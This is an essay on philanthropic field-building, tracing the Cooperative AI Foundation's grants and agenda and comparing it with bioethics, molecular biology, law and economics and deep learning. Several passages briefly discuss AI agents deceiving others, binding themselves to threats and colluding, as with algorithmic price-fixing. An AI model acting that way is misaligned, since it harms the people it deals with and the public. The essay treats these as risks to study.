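# How philanthropy builds a research field: grants, fellowships, conferences, benchmarks and prizes in cooperative AI

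## What field-building is, and how cooperative AI acquired a foundation

A research field is a group of researchers who share questions, methods, meeting places and career paths, and who see one another's work as belonging together. Field-building is spending meant to create or enlarge such a group, rather than to pay for one particular result, such as a laboratory's test of whether a drug works. A charity that builds a field hopes that in ten years people it has never met, funded by others, will be working on the questions it cares about.

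Cooperative AI, a recent case of field-building, is research on helping AI systems, people and institutions find ways to improve their joint welfare. Researchers began to organise under that name in 2020. Since 2021 the field has had its own charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which started with one philanthropic commitment of $15 million. CAIF gives research grants, runs fellowships and summer schools, organises workshops and has run a contest, so it has used most of the tools available to a funder trying to build a field.

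### What a young field lacks

A topic can attract good papers for decades without becoming a field. The computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that research on cooperation between machines should cover agents whose interests partly conflict, and should draw on other disciplines. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) made much the same recommendation. Researchers had published a great deal on cooperation in between, but the work was scattered across multi-agent systems, game theory, human-machine interaction and the design of online platforms, and had no common vocabulary.

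Such a topic lacks both intellectual and social foundations. Researchers have not agreed on which questions are worth answering or how to measure whether a new method beats an old one. Few people have trained in the topic, few employers advertise for it, no regular meeting brings its researchers together, and work on it wins little prestige. These gaps reinforce each other. A doctoral student who cannot find a supervisor or a future employer for a topic will sensibly choose another, which leaves the next student without a supervisor too. An established scientist who moves to a new topic gives up time, skill and reputation. Field-builders try to break this cycle, using tools that act at different points in it.

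| What is missing | Tool | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised questions | A published agenda and a name | Newcomers can pick a problem from a list, and authors have a common text to cite |
| Established researchers | Research grants | The money covers part of the switching cost and pays for posts in existing groups |
| New researchers, and a route to a first job | Fellowships and summer schools | Students get income, training and contacts before they settle on a specialty |
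| Meeting places | Workshops, conferences and retreats | People from separate disciplines find collaborators and learn each other's terms |
| Shared measures | Benchmarks (shared tasks with a fixed scoring rule, on which researchers compare methods) and contests (time-limited competitions on a benchmark) | Results become comparable, and an outsider can show ability without connections |
| Prestige | Recognition prizes, for work already done, and inducement prizes, which a sponsor promises in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated goal | Hiring committees and colleagues get an outside signal that the work matters |

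The pairing is rough, since a grant also confers prestige and a contest also brings people together. Nothing in the table creates permanent jobs, which depend on universities and companies deciding to hire. A small charity can fund positions in their place only while its money lasts.

### What cooperative AI studies

Suppose two people will receive $10 if they can agree how to divide it, and each has an AI agent act for them. The first agent proposes a split, and the second accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the split, both people get nothing. Both people want a deal, but each wants a larger share. This is a mixed-motive setting, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

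Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, used this game in his *Alignment Newsletter* to explain a difficulty raised by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The second agent has committed in advance to refusing unfair splits, and over many rounds it has rejected every offer below $4. The first agent wrongly infers that the second is building a reputation for toughness to attract better offers later. A reputation is no longer useful in a final, one-off round, so the first agent keeps $9 and offers $1. The second agent refuses and both owners get nothing, although a split of $6 and $4 would have been better for both. More data from the earlier rounds would not have helped, because both explanations fit that data perfectly.

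In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning each AI system with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. They use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could have done better without anyone else doing worse.

Dafoe and colleagues sorted the skills that would help into four groups, and all four apply to the $10 game. With better understanding, the first agent would have known why the second kept refusing. Communication would have let the second agent state its limit, though an agent with a limit of $2 also has reason to claim that it is $4. Commitment caused the failure here, but the ability to bind oneself also makes promises credible. Institutions, such as an arbitrator or a standing rule of equal division, could have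 settled the split before either agent made an offer. Clifton's remedy falls mostly under communication. The agents first talk until they share a model of the game, and an agent walks away if the other's model differs so much from its own that it suspects a lie.

Machine learning had paid such situations little attention. Its famous successes in chess, Go and two-player poker came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. These games are mathematically convenient but offer no chance to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to guess what kind of game each cited paper studied. Around 10 to 15 per cent of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent work went to research on games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent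 research. They acknowledged that keywords are a crude measure, but the direction of the result fits their observation that the vast majority of the 144 distinct games two players can play with two options each contain some common interest.

They also distinguished cooperative AI from research on AI alignment, which concerns what they called "vertical" problems, in which one human's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI takes the preferences of all parties as given and works on the "horizontal" problem between several principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf the agents act.

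It is not obvious that this field should grow, because cooperative skills can also do harm. An agent that understands others well can deceive them better, and one that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Firms that cooperate on prices harm their customers. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesized that large and widely distributed gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argued that greater cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, much as chess training for both players leaves the balance between them unchanged. They conceded that this cancelling works best for coercion that only redistributes wealth. It plainly fails if one side gains the skill first. The Cooperative AI Foundation responds to this risk by aiming for differential progress, which means advancing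 beneficial capabilities faster than those that can equally be used for harm. This aim is somewhat hard to reconcile with field-building, because a funder can turn down a worrying project but has much less say over what a whole body of independent researchers studies.

### From a draft to a foundation, 2019 to 2021

The research agenda preceded both the funding and the workshop. Dafoe and colleagues had a first draft of their paper in August 2019. From 4 June 2020, a shorter statement of aims was circulated to recruit co-organisers for a workshop that was still some months away. On 1 September, the statement was published at cooperativeai.com, now the foundation's address.

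The workshop took place online on 12 December 2020, as part of NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences in machine learning. The programme in *Workshop: Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) was broad. Thore Graepel of DeepMind and Allan Dafoe of Oxford began by presenting the open problems. Peter Stone spoke on robots and software agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates, and Gillian Hadfield on the rules and collective punishment that sustain cooperation among humans. James Fearon of Stanford asked whether there could be an AI of constitutional design. Kraus was both a speaker and one of the nine organisers. The full paper, by eight authors, is dated 15 December.

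Five months later, on 4 May 2021, six researchers, including Dafoe, Graepel and Hadfield, made the case to general scientific readers in a *Nature* commentary. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, and that AI researchers would have to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists to produce it. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's first web page still described it as a "forthcoming charitable entity", with three of the six researchers as prospective trustees and $15 million promised by the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. That funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

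The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says on its web page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". The order of events fits that claim, but GovAI was Dafoe's own institute, and the funder's public statement spoke of supporting the foundation's mission without mentioning the paper. A funder already looking for ways to help future generations may have needed persuading only that this one was workable. The sequence is still useful to someone planning a similar effort, because everything before May 2021 required little beyond the time of a few senior people, most of them already employed by DeepMind or a university.

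### What an agenda and a name can do

Dafoe and colleagues explicitly set out to create a research field, which they described as a bet about where productive conversations lie. They argued that these conversations were being held back by the lack of a common problem to orient many separate lines of work, a unified theory and vocabulary, and deliberate contact between communities. A workshop can supply the contact, but the orientation and vocabulary have to come from a text, which is the purpose of a published agenda. A doctoral student can take a question from the agenda and be fairly sure that somebody will care about the answer, and a reviewer or funder can use it to decide whether a proposal belongs in the field.

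The authors also chose the name deliberately. They wanted a label that described a social purpose, like AI "safety" and "fairness", rather than methods, as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" would have. They asked for a technically precise scope so that the term would not acquire "an amorphous cloud of meaning". A new label also makes a field's growth harder to measure, because some of the papers that carry it would have been written anyway under an older one.

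Research agendas can also go out of date. The *Nature* article favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, for getting AI systems to cooperate. Shah found this plausible but not obvious, and suggested that training a large language model first and then tuning it with human judgments of cooperativeness might work better. By the time CAIF published its restatement of the agenda in February 2025, language models had become the agents that mattered. In one experiment for that report, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on the American convention of pulling right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Both copies had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but when placed on the same road they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of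 40 for versions without this training.

The 2025 report is organised around three failure modes: miscoordination between agents with the same goal (as in the ambulance example), conflict between agents with different goals (as in the $10 example), and collusion, where agents cooperate when society would prefer them to compete. It lists seven risk factors that can cause these failures, including private information, selection pressures and the difficulty of making credible commitments. Hammond and colleagues presented the attention to collusion as a departure from earlier agendas, but the 2020 paper had already discussed price-fixing by algorithms in its section on downsides, so the change is mainly that collusion is more prominent. The report differs more in focusing on how harm occurs rather than on which capabilities are worth building, in drawing on security and the study of complex systems,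 and in including chapters on governance and ethics. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged leaving out almost all discussion of the benefits of multi-agent systems. A report focused on risks addresses regulators and AI safety researchers more directly than one about the promise of social intelligence.

The 2025 report has 44 authors, up from eight on the 2020 paper. This is weak evidence of a growing field, because the research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) led the report, at least three people signed both documents, and a note on the first page states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Funders' use of the *Nature* commentary and the 2025 report is better evidence that the two texts have some influence. CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the text of a $10 million joint funding call of June 2026, cites the commentary for the opportunities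 that interacting agents create and the report for the risks.

### CAIF up to late 2026

In its strategy for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) proposed to invest in a broad portfolio, learn what worked and then make bolder bets. It said that limited attention in universities, AI companies and governments was holding the topic back. By the end of that year it had made research grants, held two summer schools and a retreat for senior researchers, run a contest at NeurIPS, written an online curriculum and launched a doctoral fellowship. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, cautioned that such work typically takes years to show measurable impact, so the foundation could mostly report what it had done and why. The foundation's announcements for 2026 add a new cohort of doctoral fellows, the close of what it describes as Africa's first cooperative AI fellowship, another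 summer school, a workshop on AI and democracy, and a memo on the governance of multi-agent systems.

In spring of the same year, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* notice, advertising for its first chief executive, stated that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than expected, and that the foundation's activities, its research priorities and even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might need to evolve. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announced on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, would take the post from October. The foundation still says it wants improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, which is enough time for doctoral students to become professors. If advanced agents are already here, Goebelbecker will have to weigh spending on training people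 against spending on results that somebody can use next year.

### Counterfactual and selection effects

The counterfactual effect of a field-builder's grant or programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the spending. Results can also differ because the people or topics chosen were already more promising, and this selection effect is easily mistaken for a counterfactual effect.

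A hypothetical fellowship costs $1 million and supports 20 students out of 100 applicants. Five years later, 14 of the 20 fellows work in the field, as do 24 of the 80 unsuccessful applicants.

- The programme could take credit for all 14, at about $71,000 each.
- A more careful evaluator would note that 30 per cent of the unsuccessful applicants entered the field without help. At that rate 6 of the fellows would have done so too, which leaves 8 extra researchers at $125,000 each.
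- But the selectors picked the keenest and ablest applicants. Suppose that 10 of those 20 would have entered the field with no fellowship at all. Then the counterfactual effect is 4 researchers, at $250,000 each, and the other 4 of the evaluator's 8 come from selection.

Nobody can observe the number 10, so evaluators have to estimate it, for instance by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one.

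When CAIF chooses projects, it considers neglectedness, which includes whether the work is "likely to be done anyway", and gives low priority to problems that several research groups are already racing to solve. Some of the growth in cooperative AI since 2021 would also have come without the $15 million. Dafoe and colleagues noted that another group had published a statement with similar motivation in November 2020, a month before their own paper, though it was mostly about cooperation between humans and machines. Clifton also had an agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems that year. Companies that sell AI agents now have commercial reasons to make them work together, and CAIF and its partners in the June 2026 call expect market forces to solve some of the problems and leave others unaddressed. CAIF can best claim credit for growth in work that no company had a reason to pay for.

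## What earlier attempts to found research fields show

Cooperative AI has existed under that name for only six years, too short a time to show whether its foundation's spending will have a lasting effect. Funders have used much the same tools on older fields, and historians have had decades to argue about the results. Luke Muehlhauser compared several of these cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) when the grantmaker was starting to fund the then tiny field of research on risks from advanced AI.

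### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, Americans left medical ethics to doctors, who mostly took it to mean competently doing what was best for the patient. Heart transplants, dialysis machines and research scandals then raised questions this approach did not answer, such as who should get a scarce machine and what a research subject must be told. The historian Robert Baker, whose explanation Muehlhauser found most compelling, argues that organised medicine declined to answer them. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles alone. Many doctors also resented outside help. When Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission in 1968, the surgeon Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, called the idea "an insult to your doctors".

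Bioethics had urgent questions but almost nobody whose job was to study them. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded what became the Hastings Center in 1969, on the second floor of Callahan's house. Callahan recalled in a fiftieth-anniversary essay that neither of them had ever run an organisation or raised money. The Rockefeller Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities and individual donors paid for researchers, summer workshops, visiting scholars and a journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. If he means dollars of the time, that is very roughly $50 million to $100 million at 2021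 prices, several times the $15 million CAIF began with.

Jobs in the new field were still insecure. A former researcher recalled in Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019* that Callahan periodically warned that the money would run out within months, and that colleagues wondered where they would go if it did. Conditions improved within a few years. A philosopher who was an associate in 1984 recalled, in a comment on Callahan's essay, that by then affiliation with the center was enough to bring job offers from medical schools.

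In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent of schools did by 1984. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. A 1983 survey found them in 4.3 per cent of larger hospitals. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985 60 per cent of hospitals had one. Instructors who now had to teach medical ethics needed a textbook, and Tom Beauchamp and James Childress of the Kennedy Institute had already written one. Beauchamp had also been the main author of the Belmont Report, a government commission's statement of principles for research on human subjects.

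Philanthropy paid for people to be ready when this demand arrived, but the demand came from courts, commissions and hospitals. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, and that they "got lucky" in how large an effect they had. Baker supports his own explanation by comparing America with Europe. European doctors had the same new machines, but the British and Dutch medical societies kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists remained minor figures, so new technology alone did not create the field. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of American doctors' neglect from that of American money, because both leading institutes were in the United States.

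Funding also influenced which kind of bioethics survived. *Strategic Ambiguity* (Schütz, 2023) compares Callahan's 1973 plan for the discipline with his later regrets. Callahan had wanted bioethicists both to help with clinical decisions and to ask what the new biology meant for society. The clinical work came to dominate, and Callahan said the broader kind had been "the harder one to get money for". Schütz partly blames the plan, in which Callahan told bioethicists to start from the problems doctors believed they had. A funder who values the broad questions in a new field may have to keep funding work on them after the practical ones have found other support.

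### Molecular biology

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation hired Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, to run its natural sciences division. *The management of science* (Kohler 1976) is the main account of his work there and is based on the foundation's archives. Weaver believed that biology had many important questions but few exact methods, and that physicists and chemists had instruments few biologists used. Many biologists had already made the same point, but Weaver was unusual, in Kohler's account, because he chose the research himself. In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities had mostly given universities buildings and endowments, and one of them had spent only 1.6 per cent of its $16 million for the natural sciences directly on research.

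Weaver's typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years, often for a project that brought together physical scientists and biologists. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 such projects. One grant paid Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University to use heavy water in biological experiments. Another paid Theodor Svedberg in Sweden to develop the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution fast enough to separate large molecules such as proteins. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver and his staff looked for researchers whose work already crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take on biological problems.

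The foundation's trustees were uneasy about choosing research in this way, and in 1934 they asked outside scientists to review the programme. Simon Flexner, who led the review, objected that the plan would draw scientists to topics because there was money in them, and he doubted that mathematicians and physicists should steer biology. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee in charge of the wider appraisal, kept the programme but told its officers to stay sceptical of their own hopes. The Depression also helped the programme by forcing Weaver to drop earth science and other side interests and concentrate on a single theme.

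By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and Kohler traces many of them to Weaver's grants. Weaver coined the name "molecular biology" in 1938. By the 1950s governments and companies were paying for much more of this research than the foundation could. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Weaver himself argued for winding the programme down, and it closed in 1951 after 18 years. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA two years later.

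Historians disagree about how much credit the Rockefeller Foundation deserves for molecular biology. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, states that the foundation rooted the new science "almost singlehandedly". The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged this kind of claim in 1982, and four other historians published replies. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) describes the dispute. Abir-Am accepted that Rockefeller money had been steady and had sped up the use of physical techniques in the life sciences. But she dated molecular biology as a discipline to the 1960s, after governments had replaced private foundations as the main funders, and argued that the foundation's contribution to it was more apparent than real. García Deister also disputes the idea that the foundation identified the fundamental problems of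 biology and scientists then solved them. Her example is François Jacob and Jacques Monod's 1961 model of how bacteria switch genes on and off, which historians could call the solution to such a problem only in retrospect.

Kohler's claim is more modest than the Roundtable's, and most of it survives the criticism. He credits Weaver with changing what existing disciplines did, above all biochemistry, but also shows that Weaver declined to build a new one. In 1938 Weaver described biophysics as an orphan subject, which able young physicists avoided because it did not offer "a reasonable chance for a permanent job". The foundation was unwilling to endow the professorships, build the laboratories and recruit the students needed to change that. Weaver preferred biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, where universities already supplied the jobs. Even in those fields, he wrote in 1936, a considerable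 part of the money had bought more research "without changing, in any significant way, the nature or quality" of it. The grants probably explain much of the early spread of the new instruments among biologists, but much less of why universities had departments of molecular biology thirty years later.

### Law and economics

Law and economics is the study of how legal rules affect people's incentives. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because a conservative charity, the Volker Fund, had paid to bring the scholar Aaron Director there. Steven Teles tells its history in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser thought might be the most impressive of the more than fifty histories he read or skimmed.

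The new approach produced plenty of results. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that went from idea to acceptance by a leading journal in four days. But the approach lacked people trained in both subjects and had a foothold in only a few law schools. Henry Manne, a law professor who was good at raising money, set out to change both. He ran courses of several weeks that taught economics to law professors and later to federal judges, founded a research centre, and arranged fellowships for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one of his courses, though attendance alone does not show that they ruled differently afterwards. Teles believes that the professors and judges came because the courses were intellectually exciting, and that the professional networks that later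 proved so valuable were a by-product.

The John M. Olin Foundation learned about the subject from Manne and became its largest funder. From the early 1980s it paid for programmes at the most prestigious law schools, expecting other schools to copy them. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, eight more schools accepted Olin money for programmes of their own between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, or over $9 million in 2017 dollars.

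Conservative donors were much less successful when they paid for law firms to bring cases in the public interest. They organised the first firms by region, which tied them to local businessmen who abandoned their free-market principles whenever government favours helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost everything the movement had built. He told donors to organise by issue, depend less on business, compete for students in the universities and stop paying for activities that were easy to count but had little effect. Several foundations accepted this advice and moved their money over the following years, some of it to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and some to a second generation of law firms. These firms brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them,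 a far better record than any of the earlier firms had.

This is better evidence than a single success, because donors with similar aims paid for two kinds of firm in the same country and got different results. The comparison is still imperfect, since the later firms argued before a more conservative judiciary and could learn from their predecessors' mistakes. Muehlhauser also warns, in discussing the related spread of free-market economics, that the approach may depend on ideas that benefit rich donors. Research on cooperation between AI systems has some commercial appeal, but it may also produce conclusions that AI companies dislike.

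Teles advises against copying the organisations that conservatives built, because they were designed to address the movement's particular weaknesses. He recommends making many varied bets and learning from them, relying more on the judgment of people close to the work than on narrow measurements. CAIF's plan to start with a broad portfolio and make bolder bets later follows the same logic. The plan will work only if someone is willing to tell the foundation which of its bets have failed, as Horowitz told his readers.

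### Deep learning

In deep learning, a program adjusts a network with many layers of simple computing units until it gives the right output. In the early 2000s most machine learning specialists thought simpler methods had overtaken such networks. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto disagreed. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that connects researchers at different universities, backed a programme he directed called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its members included Yann LeCun of New York University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal.

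The neural network researchers CIFAR funded already had university posts and a clear question, but they lacked colleagues who took it seriously and had trouble getting papers accepted. CIFAR paid for regular meetings and gave members modest support, at far less than the cost of a new laboratory. In 2006 Hinton and two co-authors published a way of training deep networks one layer at a time, which revived interest in them. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and within a few years most of the field had switched to deep learning. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credited CIFAR with bringing together the group behind the revival. They knew the programme well, but they were not neutral judges of it because they were its leading beneficiaries.

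The 2012 victory also depended on things that CIFAR did not supply. Krizhevsky trained the network on graphics chips developed for video games, using more than a million images that another team had labelled. The network did not use the layer-by-layer method of 2006. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, outside the CIFAR programme, had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with deep networks trained on the same kind of chip. Deep learning would therefore probably have arrived without CIFAR, perhaps a little later. The programme more plausibly helped keep a group of researchers working together for eight years, longer than most research grants last, while the idea was unfashionable. They and their students were then ready when the data and chips became available.

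### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Supporters of cryonics hope to preserve people at very low temperatures until future doctors can revive them. Companies have offered the service since the 1960s, but by the time of Muehlhauser's review they had preserved only about 250 people. In the 1980s Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would assemble almost any object atom by atom. In 2003 the American government allocated $3.7 billion to research at the molecular scale but set aside none of it for Drexler's idea. Most of the money went to chemists and materials scientists, whose work is now called nanotechnology.

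Muehlhauser found the same two mistakes in both histories. Advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in the fields closest to their own. The publicity annoyed those scientists, some of whom wrongly suspected that it had brought in large sums of money, and they kept the newcomers out. According to a history by a cryonics advocate, who may be biased, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional societies to block new members who supported cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Philanthropists kept both fields going, but could not get them the recruits and research funds that neighbouring scientists controlled.

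Muehlhauser acknowledges a simpler explanation, that both fields may have stayed small because their central claims looked doubtful. He is very uncertain whether better manners would have made much difference. The successful cases also show that a new field can survive conflict with neighbouring fields. Bioethicists offended many doctors. Baird recalled that Richard Posner, one of the leaders of law and economics, would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles explaining that everybody else was "100 percent wrong". But Posner had published arguments that his opponents had to answer, and bioethicists had courts and government commissions as an audience. Advocates of cryonics had neither, and they needed the approval of the people they were insulting.

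Researchers in cooperative AI depend on neighbouring fields at least as much, since most of them will look for jobs and reviewers in computer science or economics. Early researchers used the field's founding texts to recruit allies from those disciplines, and CAIF has no reason to change that approach.

### The obvious methods and the missing failures

One of Muehlhauser's two main conclusions was that funders have tried most of the obvious ways of building a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these "often work". His typical example is the John A. Hartford Foundation, which from the early 1980s focused almost entirely on the medical care of old people. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Some had disappointing results, but many worked well. The foundation also helped get questions about old age into medical licensing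 exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject.

The second conclusion was that fields differed greatly in who funded them, how actively funders directed the work, and how much outside events drove their growth. American environmentalism grew mainly through many small donors and volunteers. One of its most powerful legal tools, the right to sue government agencies that fail to study the environmental effects of their projects, came from vague wording in a 1969 law that the main environmental groups had little part in writing. Grants made to those groups in 1968 would have looked very successful by 1975, for reasons that had little to do with the grants themselves.

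These conclusions rest on a selective set of cases. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled AI risk research and had good histories available, and historians seldom write books about fields that disappeared. The result is survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by the cases that lasted. Suppose 100 funders each try to found a field, and 90 of them pay for workshops and fellowships. Eighteen of those 90 succeed, as do 2 of the 10 who pay for neither. The success rate is 20 per cent in both groups, so workshops and fellowships made no difference. Yet a historian who studies only the 20 successful fields will find workshops and fellowships in 18 of them, and may well conclude that they work.

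The wider literature on philanthropy has the same weakness. The case studies that Coefficient Giving commissioned, listed on its *History of Philanthropy* page, deal mostly with successful campaigns, such as the one for marriage equality, and with organisations that still exist. Even the failures in Muehlhauser's review are well known. Cryonics companies are still in business, and several books discuss Drexler's ideas. An attempt that ended after two workshops and a newsletter would leave almost nothing to study.

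One partial remedy is to look inside successful funders for the projects they abandoned. Kohler's archival work makes this possible for the Rockefeller Foundation. In the 1920s the foundation had a programme in "human biology", covering heredity, race and the brain, which ended when the foundation reorganised in 1928. Weaver's programme began as part of a plan for "psychobiology", a science of human behaviour that would draw on research into hormones and sex. The early claims for it were too optimistic, and he was relieved to hand those subjects to another division in 1937. The foundation thus had failures as well as a celebrated success, all with the same money and prestige behind them. Together with the first conservative law firms, these cases suggest that the obvious tools are not enough on their own, but nobody has measured how often the tools fail.

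A weaker form of Muehlhauser's first conclusion is still useful to someone planning a field. Successful fields in many different subjects have used the standard tools, and there is no sign that a funder needs to invent new ones. The choice of subject and timing probably matters more.

### New tools as a rival explanation

Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields across science and concluded that each became possible through a new method or instrument. Particle detectors led to high-energy physics, for example, and microscopy techniques to neuroscience. New statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible. Krauss found that these fields did not have greater funding, large teams or particular theories in common.

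This fits several of the cases well. Weaver's grants spread the use of the ultracentrifuge and isotopes, deep learning grew quickly when researchers had fast chips and large image collections, and Manne taught lawyers a method that economists had already developed. Bioethics fits less easily because, although new machines raised its questions, bioethicists answered them with much older philosophical and legal arguments.

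Krauss's evidence also has limits. About a quarter of the fields are the study of a tool, as with X-ray crystallography, so their link to a tool is true almost by definition. The sample includes only fields that came into being, so survivorship bias is again a problem. Measuring how often a new tool leads to a field would also require counting the tools that led to none. And a tool can be necessary for a field without determining when the field appears. For example, economic reasoning was available to lawyers for generations before law and economics spread through American law schools.

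Tools and money are also not really alternatives, because somebody has to pay for the tools. Rockefeller grants paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. If Krauss is broadly right, a funder should ask what researchers can do now that they could not do five years ago. If they can do much more, money for training and shared equipment can spread the new method quickly. If they can do nothing new, a large programme of workshops and fellowships is premature, and the funder would do better to help develop a method or to support a few people patiently, as CIFAR did.

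Cooperative AI looks better placed by this test than it did in 2020. Researchers can now run thousands of negotiations between language-model agents, changing one condition at a time. Doing this with human volunteers would be slow and expensive. Software that makes such experiments easy to repeat may help the field as much as another meeting.

### What to look for before spending

None of the successful fields met all of the following conditions at the start. Bioethics, for instance, had almost no jobs. A funder must either pay to meet the missing conditions or wait until they are met.

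- Somebody outside the field will need its answers. American courts, hospitals and government commissions needed bioethicists. A funder should be able to name the regulators, companies or courts that would use the research, and say roughly when.
- The neighbouring experts are either willing to help or dispensable. American doctors had left medical ethics to others, but cryonics could not grow without cryobiologists. It is worth asking the people who control jobs, journals and grants nearby what they think of the newcomers.
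- Newcomers can learn the basic method quickly and get early results with it. Law professors could pick up useful economics in a few weeks on Manne's courses and then apply it to subjects that no economist had touched.
- The tools exist, or a grant could produce them. Weaver could move instruments from physics and chemistry into biology because physicists and chemists had already invented many of them.
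- There are technical results to show before the publicity starts. Drexler had a famous idea and a large popular audience, but too little laboratory work to persuade chemists.
- At least one capable person is prepared to spend a decade recruiting people and raising money. Manne and Callahan both did so. The funder should also ask who would take over if that person left.
- Permanent jobs are in sight. Their absence kept young physicists out of biophysics in 1938, and Weaver chose to work through disciplines that already had them.
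- The funder can wait, and will listen to bad news. CIFAR supported its group for eight years before the ImageNet victory, and conservative foundations changed course after Horowitz told them that much of their spending had failed.

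## Research grants: choosing projects and paying scientists to change direction

A research grant pays a scientist, usually through a university, to carry out an agreed piece of work. Weaver used such grants to interest physicists and chemists in biology, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) uses them to interest game theorists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers in cooperation. The 12 grants that CAIF listed in December 2024 total roughly $3.1 million. A funder has to set criteria, decide whether to found a lab or fund a single project, set the size of the grants, publish a call for proposals and pick the winners.

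### What counts as a good project

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) began with three criteria that a growing number of philanthropies use: importance, neglectedness and tractability. CAIF considers research important if it is likely to help make advanced AI systems more cooperative, to everybody's benefit, so a theorem that game theorists admire may not qualify. Research is neglected if nobody else is likely to do it, and tractable if researchers have a good chance of making progress on it.

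Suppose a funder must choose between a faster negotiating assistant and a method for detecting threats between AI agents. Each would cost £150,000 and has an even chance of success. The assistant would be worth £1 million to society, but there is an 80 per cent chance that a company will soon build it anyway. Its expected counterfactual value is therefore £1 million × 0.5 × 0.2, or £100,000, which is less than it costs. The detection method would be worth only £600,000, but the chance that somebody else will build it is 20 per cent, so its expected counterfactual value is £600,000 × 0.5 × 0.8, or £240,000. The detection method is the better choice, although a funder who ignored the chance of somebody else doing the work would pick the assistant.

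Nobody has such figures for a real proposal. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *Research Grants 2025* that neglectedness is often hard to judge. As a rule of thumb, it told applicants that it is unlikely to fund work aimed at patents or commercially valuable results, because such work can usually find other money. It also told them that the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives. A proposal about a team of robots with the same objective would therefore score lower on impact.

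Reviewers now answer five questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* keeps versions of the original three and adds questions about cost-effectiveness and risk. On risk, reviewers ask whether a project might cause harm, such as by helping someone develop more dangerous systems, and whether the applicants are managing that danger properly.

### Telling helpful capabilities from harmful ones

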